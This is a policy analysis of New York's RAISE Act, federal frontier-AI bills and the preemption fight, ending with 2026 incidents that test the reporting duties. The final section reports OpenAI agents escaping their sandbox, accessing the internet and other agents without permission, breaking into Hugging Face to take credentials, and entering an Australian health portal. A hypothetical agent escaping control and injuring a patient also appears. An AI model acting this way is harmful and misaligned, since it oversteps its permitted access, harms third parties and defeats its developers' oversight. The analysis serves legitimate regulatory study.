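The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. Section 1428 excludes only their contact information from the list. It doesn't specify whether the list should include the developers' owners, so the office could probably publish the owners as well.

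Registered developers also pay for the office, in "pro rata shares" of its direct and indirect costs. The section does not specify how to calculate the shares. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay the same as one with $500 million if the shares were equal, but 40 times as much if they were proportional to revenue. A developer that stayed off the register would increase the others' shares, which gives them a reason to report it. Although developers pay for the office, they can't replace it with a more lenient supervisor, as a company can replace an auditor it hires itself.

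### A register of companies without their models

The disclosure statement does not describe what a model can do. McKernon and colleagues' 2024 design would have required a 12-field entry for Plover, and New York's filing would cover only the first field, the developer's identity. It omits the model's name, training compute, test results and the security of its weights. If Tern trained a successor ten times the size of Plover and far better at hacking, Tern's statement would still be accurate and the company would have no reason to renew it early.

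This also makes missing developers harder to find. Officials can look for a company's revenue in its accounts, but neither the disclosure statement nor the transparency report gives a model's training compute. Each company therefore decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. The National Law Review advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, but the act doesn't require them to send it to the office.

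The register still has some uses. Officials who learn of a dangerous flaw in Plover will know whom to call. A company that has registered as a large frontier developer will also find it hard to argue later that the heavier duties do not apply to it. For the same reason, a company close to the thresholds may hesitate to register.

The office could make the register more informative without new legislation. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", which could include the name and training compute of each frontier model. The act also allows the office to consider more reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, which weakens an objection a developer might raise, that the legislature listed only facts about companies. Adding these two fields would be worthwhile, since Tern already has to calculate Plover's compute for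 the European Commission.

### The cost of not registering

After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or to correct false information. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, or 0.073% of $500 million, the revenue a company must exceed to be covered. The office can also recover any unpaid share of its costs, but the section adds no surcharge.

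A fine this small will not deter a company that has a strong reason to stay off the register. Most large developers have no such reason, because their models are well known and the form is short.

The attorney general can separately sue a large frontier developer for larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties cover the same kinds of failure as California's, including failure to publish or send a required document. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, counts the disclosure statement among the required documents. This reading fits section 1428, which imposes its daily fine "in addition to any other penalty". If Wiley is right, a first offender that stayed off the register for a year could owe up to $1,365,000, or about 0.27% of $500 million.

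The penalty clause in section 1428 probably doesn't cover a business that runs an unregistered developer's model on its own servers. The clause applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a model without a current filing, but it refers to a filing "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. If the clause did cover the business, it would resemble the ban on using unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023.

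The RAISE Act forbids an unregistered developer to operate but provides only for money penalties, not for an order to stop. The attorney general might still get such an order under New York's Executive Law, which lets her ask a court to stop a business that persistently acts illegally, because the act leaves existing remedies in place. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that a spokesperson declined to detail how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

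### Incident reports, quarterly summaries and new rules

The state will learn more about the models themselves from other reports, including those on critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size must report such an incident within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the final text of the act in the New York State Senate's copy of the amending bill.

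Suppose a Plover agent escapes Tern's control and disrupts a clinic's equipment, injuring a patient. Tern learns this at 9 a.m. on Monday, and its engineers confirm the cause on Friday. The report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, because Tern already had good reason on Monday to believe an incident had occurred. California would allow 15 days. The 24-hour alert for imminent danger, which California also requires, doesn't replace the report to the state, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) points out.

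Three days is enough time to file the report, which needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. It is often not enough to find out why the incident happened. Tern may send an amended report when it learns more, but does not have to. The EU's Code of Practice is better on this point because it requires regular updates and a final report. New York's office could adopt a similar rule, since the act expressly lets it ask for "post-critical safety incident information".

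The office must review the incident reports that developers send, but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the National Law Review, the department's guidance makes these summaries due within 30 days after each calendar quarter, though a developer can agree on another reasonable schedule with the office. On the quarterly schedule, a warning could come late. If Tern's engineers started using a new model as an agent in early January 2027, the office might not receive the summary until 30 April, almost four months later.

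As in California, the incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the public records law. The office can pass them to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would be useful because New York's reporting deadline is earlier, so its officials may hear of an incident up to 12 days before California's do.

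From January 2028, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized information about incidents and any recommended changes to the law. The act names only the governor and leading legislators as recipients, though *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a news story from the local radio station WRFA, describes the report as public.

The power to write rules may turn out to be the most important difference from California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California gave its agency no comparable power, and suggests that the Department of Financial Services may seek a leading role in AI similar to the one it has in cybersecurity. For example, the office could require developers to send it their frameworks, which the act only requires them to publish. The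 office can also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports if they send New York copies.

The office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, but the act does not authorize it to ban a dangerous model or raise the penalties.

### What changed between June 2025 and March 2026

The legislature passed a considerably different bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that the legislature replace much of it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The second chamber passed the replacement on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repealed the earlier text and substituted a new article modelled largely on California's law.

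The main changes were:

| Subject | Bill of June 2025 | Amendment of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Covered only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves |
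| Deaths or serious injuries in the definition of the worst harm | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it raised the risk of such harm | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | No special office | An office with a register and the power to make rules |

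The earlier thresholds come from Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, and the earlier penalties come from the legal site JD Supra. According to PYMNTS, the earlier version also allowed the attorney general to seek court orders, which the final penalty section does not mention.

The change to the distillation rule left out some potentially dangerous models. Suppose Tern trained a small model on Plover's answers, using 10^25 operations at a cost of about $11 million, and the small model became nearly as capable as Plover. The June bill would have treated it as a frontier model. The final act doesn't, because the model's compute is a tenth of the threshold.

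The June bill also set a safety standard. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a developer would have had to write a protocol with reasonable protections against critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties or at least $1 billion of damage. The protocol would also have had to describe tests for an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, and be specific enough for a reader to tell easily whether the company had followed it. A promise from Tern of "appropriate controls" on access to Plover's weights would not have been specific enough.

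Hochul's objection has some force against the term "unreasonable risk" because, as another Mondaq article notes, the bill did not say how much risk was unreasonable. A developer could have tested carefully and still not known whether a release was lawful. But vagueness was no reason to drop the duty to report stolen weights, which is clearer than much of what replaced it. According to the National Law Review, the earlier definition of a safety incident included theft, escape or accidental release of the weights, unauthorized use of a model, and critical failures of its controls.

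The final act keeps part of the requirement to be specific. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of ten subjects, whereas one in California must describe how the developer "approaches" them. The two states' frameworks cover the same subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York's wording gives its attorney general a better argument against a vague framework.

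The final act also drops a requirement that developers make unredacted protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Developers must still keep unredacted copies of what they publish for five years, but the act doesn't expressly entitle the office to see them. Mondaq lists an annual independent audit in the earlier version, and the National Law Review lists a ban on retaliation against employees who report dangers, but these may come from still earlier drafts. The final act contains neither, so an employee would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

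The amendment also postponed the RAISE Act's start date to 1 January 2027. Under the June bill, the Act would have taken effect 90 days after signing, in March 2026. None of its duties were therefore in force when AI agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026.

In the governor's press release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, still called the agreed version "the strongest AI transparency law in the country". That was a fair description in December 2025. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was much shorter than California's, its penalties for repeat offenders were higher, and it had an office that could ask developers for more information. Illinois has since matched the 72-hour deadline and added an audit requirement. The June bill was, however, a stronger safety law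 than the agreed version.

### The office, the portal and the first registrations

In her State of the State address in January 2026, Hochul announced the new office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September she named its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already preparing for the law, WRFA reports, and the office planned to hire more in the following months. Hochul was also considering adding a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms to the law, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

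The registration portal opened on 10 November. A developer creates an account, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and enters the information for the disclosure statement. The department has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. Registration becomes compulsory when section 1428 takes effect in January, not in November as some reports said. A developer that waits until January must file before it does any further work on a frontier model in the state.

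On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The centre started with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state, which SUNY (2026) had announced in January. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says the centre will bring together more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems on the computers of Empire AI, a public-private research project. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University lead the centre for now. Morrisett told CBS News (*Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*) that the centre could, for example, work on preventing agents from escaping their test environments.

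The centre will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. Its staff could tell officials whether a threshold in Tern's framework makes technical sense, which few financial regulators can judge. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers could buy access to Plover like any other customer, but they could not test an unreleased model unless Tern let them. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses.

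Attorney General Letitia James set up her own team a week later. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and give technical help to other investigators. According to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), her office was still recruiting lawyers for the unit in late November. In September the office had asked industry workers to report dangerous and possibly illegal activity. Such reports could be valuable because the disclosure statement gives officials almost nothing for catching a false account of a model.

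The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. It is unclear whether either had done so by the end of November 2026, and the office does not have to publish its list before 1 January. Once the list is published, it will be easy to notice if a company as well known as OpenAI is missing, but much harder to notice the absence of a large company that trains a frontier model only for its own use.

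## The federal bills of 2026 and the dispute over state law

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would create a national version of New York's register. It would also stop New York, California and Illinois from enforcing much of their own law on frontier models. The bill goes further than the state laws by having outside organisations judge whether the largest developers have reduced their risks enough, and by letting the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing or using a model.

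The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. As Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and sorts the developers above it by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

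| Tier | Revenue, with affiliates | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Framework, yearly audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

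A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. This is the wrong way round for compute, because better training methods keep reducing the number of operations a dangerous model needs. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could break into power companies, only Congress could bring it under the act.

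Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework covering nearly the same subjects as the one California requires, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for its contents. California lets Tern Labs, the imaginary developer, keep its promises vague, while a federal rule could make Tern name the test result at which it would hold back its Plover model. How much this improves safety would depend on how the Under Secretary writes the rule.

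Each large developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted records, though the developer could restrict copying and require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as in Illinois.

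All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which the bill defines more broadly than the state laws do. If a thief copied Plover's weights, or Tern lost control of the model, Tern would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. A violation could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation, so a report ten days late could cost Tern up to $10 million.

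### Who would register and who would need a licence

Developers would have to register, and verifiers would need a licence. Starting a year after enactment, a large or very large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. The statement would contain almost exactly what New York requires, but developers would renew it every year instead of every two years. They would also pay fees to cover the cost of the register. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the developers that had filed.

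The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a statement because a model looks dangerous. It also repeats the main defect of New York's register, since the statement need not name any model. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. A company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI to be covered, so a full year of fines, $3.65 million, would be under 0.4% of that spending. The bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day might also apply, because the registration duty is in the same section, but a court could decide that the registration fine replaces it.

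Smaller frontier developers would not register, and the yearly auditors would not need to register or hold a licence. The licence is for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess very large developers. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

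The FRONTIER Act would apply the same rules to American and foreign developers that operate in US commerce. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has instead included a register of foreign developers in her draft bill. The draft would also give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from her office. Officials could use a foreign register to find out whom to contact about a model, but they would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American property or customers.

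### What the verifiers would judge

A verifier would report on a very large developer at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time so that the company could not ask for a softer version before officials saw it. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it would correct any faults, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether the plan was enough. If the verifier concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding, it would have to submit a further report within seven days.

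Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defended this arrangement in its questions and answers on the June draft, arguing that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. The usual conflict of interest remains, because the developer picks the verifier. But the Under Secretary could order a second assessment to check the first, much as inspectors repeated some of the pollution measurements in the Gujarat experiment. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

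The verifier would judge whether the safeguards were good enough, whereas the yearly auditor would check only whether the company had kept its promises. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a model can pass without a safeguard that is worth buying. In the earlier example, a $10 million safeguard would remove an expected harm of $50 million. If the model's expected benefits were worth $3 billion, it would pass easily even if Tern refused to buy the safeguard. Under the reasonable care standard in California's vetoed SB 1047, a court would probably have expected Tern to buy it. The Under Secretary could improve the test by having verifiers also check whether any worthwhile safeguard was missing.

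It is also unclear whether a developer would have to follow a verifier's advice. Tern would have to describe what it had done or intended to do, and could pay up to $1 million a day for failing to submit the description. The bill does not expressly penalise Tern for leaving the fault in place, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could require Tern to fix the fault.

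Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the verifier's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would accept work in which one missed danger could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, verifiers' main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence, so the Under Secretary would need enough expert staff to recognise a bad assessment.

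The bill provides little for such a staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill has neither. Developers' fees would cover only the register. Congress could appropriate money separately, but the Under Secretary would have just 180 days after enactment to issue the rules for frameworks and verifiers.

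### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop all work on the model or only part of it, such as access for customers whose identities the developer had not checked. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

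Suppose a verifier finds that Plover can shut down power grids by itself. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, and on 1 March the Secretary serves Tern with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Tern would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too imminent.

Tern then has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. If Tern applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest. To keep Plover stopped, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one expires and find in writing that the risk exists. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

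Tern could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until then, a court could lift the provisional order only if Tern claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A mistaken order could therefore delay a company by about six weeks. This is a serious drawback, but so is letting a dangerous model run while a judge studies the evidence, and the short limit is a reasonable compromise.

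The time limit could also end a provisional order while the model is still dangerous. A Secretary who missed the April deadline by a day could not issue a final order, and could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts. Letting a judge grant a short extension would be safer.

The wording of the trigger is ambiguous. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary stop a model that presents such a chance today, even if no disaster is near. That reading might cover OpenAI's Astra, which the company itself rated Critical for hacking. A court would probably give "imminent" more weight, but Congress could settle the question by specifying how soon the harm must be expected.

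An order would normally also cover altered versions of Plover and later models trained substantially on Plover's outputs, so Tern could not avoid the order by distilling Plover into a new model. The order would do little about weights that Tern had already published.

This would be the only procedure any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would protect developers from improvised orders. It would also concentrate the power in one political appointee, who would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. Congress would receive each order within three days, and the Secretary would publish final orders with redactions, so a politically motivated order would at least attract attention.

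### Other proposals for stopping a model

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security the emergency power to order action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

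That duty would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, because an order to stop a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out. But the two bills conflict over who gives the order. The FRONTIER Act would void emergency restrictions imposed under any other law unless that law expressly referred to the Act's procedure, so Congress would have to reconcile the bills before passing both.

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would let the government stop models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026). That trigger resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors were still taking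 advice on the bill's text.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for legislation. His proposals include embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had promised in September to admit. Such evaluators could notice a dangerous model during training, months before a verifier's next report, but someone would still need the legal power to act on their warning.

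Anthropic has an obvious interest in these rules because they would bind both it and its competitors. A law requiring embedded evaluators would add little to its burden and remove any advantage a less careful rival might gain by refusing them. The proposal may still be right, but Congress has reason to look hardest at what the draft leaves out, since a company is unlikely to volunteer for duties that would hurt only itself.

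Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, has proposed charters for AI companies, which would in effect be licences to exist. The government could withdraw a charter without proving that a particular model is about to cause a disaster, for example if a company repeatedly lied to inspectors. But closing a company would also shut down its harmless products, so officials might hesitate to use the power against a large one. A hostile administration might use it too readily.

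Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, a term that usually means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A ban would let officials act before any sign of an emergency, but it would be hard to decide when a company is breaking it. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and after training the forbidden system may already exist. A workable ban would need a measurable limit that applied earlier, such as a cap on training compute, which would also stop some harmless models.

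### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Congress can override state law by setting either a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. If that rule is a ceiling, a state can't require reports within 24 hours. If it is a floor, a state can set the 24-hour deadline but can't let developers wait 15 days.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The clause on audits also covers any requirement that a developer register as a condition of working on a model, so the Act would probably preempt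 New York's register.

The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, and a developer would answer that a ban on enforcing state laws makes little sense if it exempts existing ones. The sponsor's summary supports the developer, but judges give more weight to the text of a statute.

The July bill preserves generally applicable state laws, such as those behind California's suit against OpenAI. It also preserves state rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and rules for state governments' own use of AI. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, since it is outside the three areas, and this matters because the bill contains no such protection. The June draft was broader. According to Saxena, Trahan's office had expected it to override a California law that makes developers publish summaries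 of their training data. The July bill would affect such a summary only if the summary related to catastrophic risk.

The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years unless Congress renewed it. The July bill would displace them with no end date. It also sets no start date for the displacement, so state laws would give way as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal duties to have a framework and an audit would begin a year later. A developer could therefore stop following its California framework at once and have no federal framework to follow for up to 12 months. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement began.

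On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would stand. The full text was still to come, according to her news release as carried by Targeted News Service. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

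A federal floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a state demanded incident reports within 24 hours but only when someone had been injured, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours and also covered stolen model weights. The state's rule would have a stricter deadline but cover fewer kinds of incidents. If a court compared the laws as a whole, the state might lose its shorter deadline. Comparing them duty by duty would let the state keep that deadline and leave the broader federal duty in place. The bill should specify duty-by-duty comparison, which is easier to apply and protects more people.

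### The case for one rulebook and the states' reply

The technology industry argues that differing state laws slow AI adoption. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption. The group also counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

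These figures are weak evidence against the frontier laws. The savings depend on CCIA's own assumptions, and the estimate covers all kinds of state AI laws. A bakery that uses a chatbot has no duties under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, so it has no reason to delay because of them.

A stronger argument for a single rule is that it would simplify reporting during an emergency. From 2027, a developer whose model escaped its control would have to check three states' definitions, meet deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days, and file with three offices while its engineers were still trying to contain the model. One federal report would save time, but Congress could have a single report sent to every state without forbidding states to ask for more.

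State officials and their allies answer that Congress would remove existing protections in return for promises. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the June draft. They warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

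The dispute crosses party lines. Hendrix recounts in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft had backers in both parties, but that Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said it could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

A federal ceiling would be easier to defend if the federal duties were already in force, well funded and at least as strict as the state ones. The July bill has stricter rules on stolen weights and verification than the state laws do, but its office has no authorised budget and a future Congress might neglect it. A federal floor would make developers duplicate some work, but it would leave working state laws in place if the federal system failed.

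### Pressure from the White House and the courts

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

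An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and a president needs a statute to rely on to do the same. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection days after Trump signed the order. States can also argue that the president may not attach conditions to grants without authorisation from Congress.

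In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argues that existing federal regulation overrides conflicting state AI laws, such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law, so courts would not have to accept that interpretation.

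Political pressure has been more effective. On 12 February 2026 a White House office told the majority leader of Utah's Senate, in a letter with no legal force, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the June primary and won the seat.

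Lawsuits have also led a state to change its law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was broader than the frontier statutes. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on notices. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's decision does not show that the suits would have succeeded, because a legislature may change a law to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

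A challenge to the frontier laws would probably use two constitutional arguments. One is that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce. A California framework affects what a developer does elsewhere, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar attack on California's rules for pork, most of which comes from farms in other states. California's frontier law applies equally to local and outside companies, which makes this argument difficult.

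The other argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a framework requirement also forces it to state opinions on a disputed subject. The state would answer that test results and security procedures are facts about a product. That answer is convincing for incident reports but less so for a company's view of which risks are acceptable, so a court might uphold most of a frontier law and strike down part of it.

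### Where the bills stood at the end of November

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. At that point Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill. The AI Kill Switch Act was before the House, while the SAFE AI Act was still an outline. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

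In the meantime, the main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at the White House in September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The FRONTIER Act would make internal controls and outside audits mandatory and penalize violations. If Tern had signed the accord and then dismissed its auditor, it would have risked only its reputation, while under the bill it could owe up to $1 million a day.

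The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain because a Republican still holds the presidency. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill. They would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted.

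## The AI agent incidents of 2026 tested against the reporting duties

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Both events happened during OpenAI's training and testing, and no US federal law required the company to report either. Whether any other law did depends mostly on how the American state laws define a "critical safety incident" and how the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident".

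### Who knew, and when

Early signs of the Hugging Face attack appeared in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent communicating with other agents and accessing the internet without permission, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The managers who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know the extent of this activity. From 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials and some private data.

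Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. OpenAI staff connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, and the company publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

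The Australian breach took much longer to come out. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an experimental model researching public spending on medicines entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched billions of earlier training and test runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

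Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public a few days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion.

### Was either event a critical safety incident?

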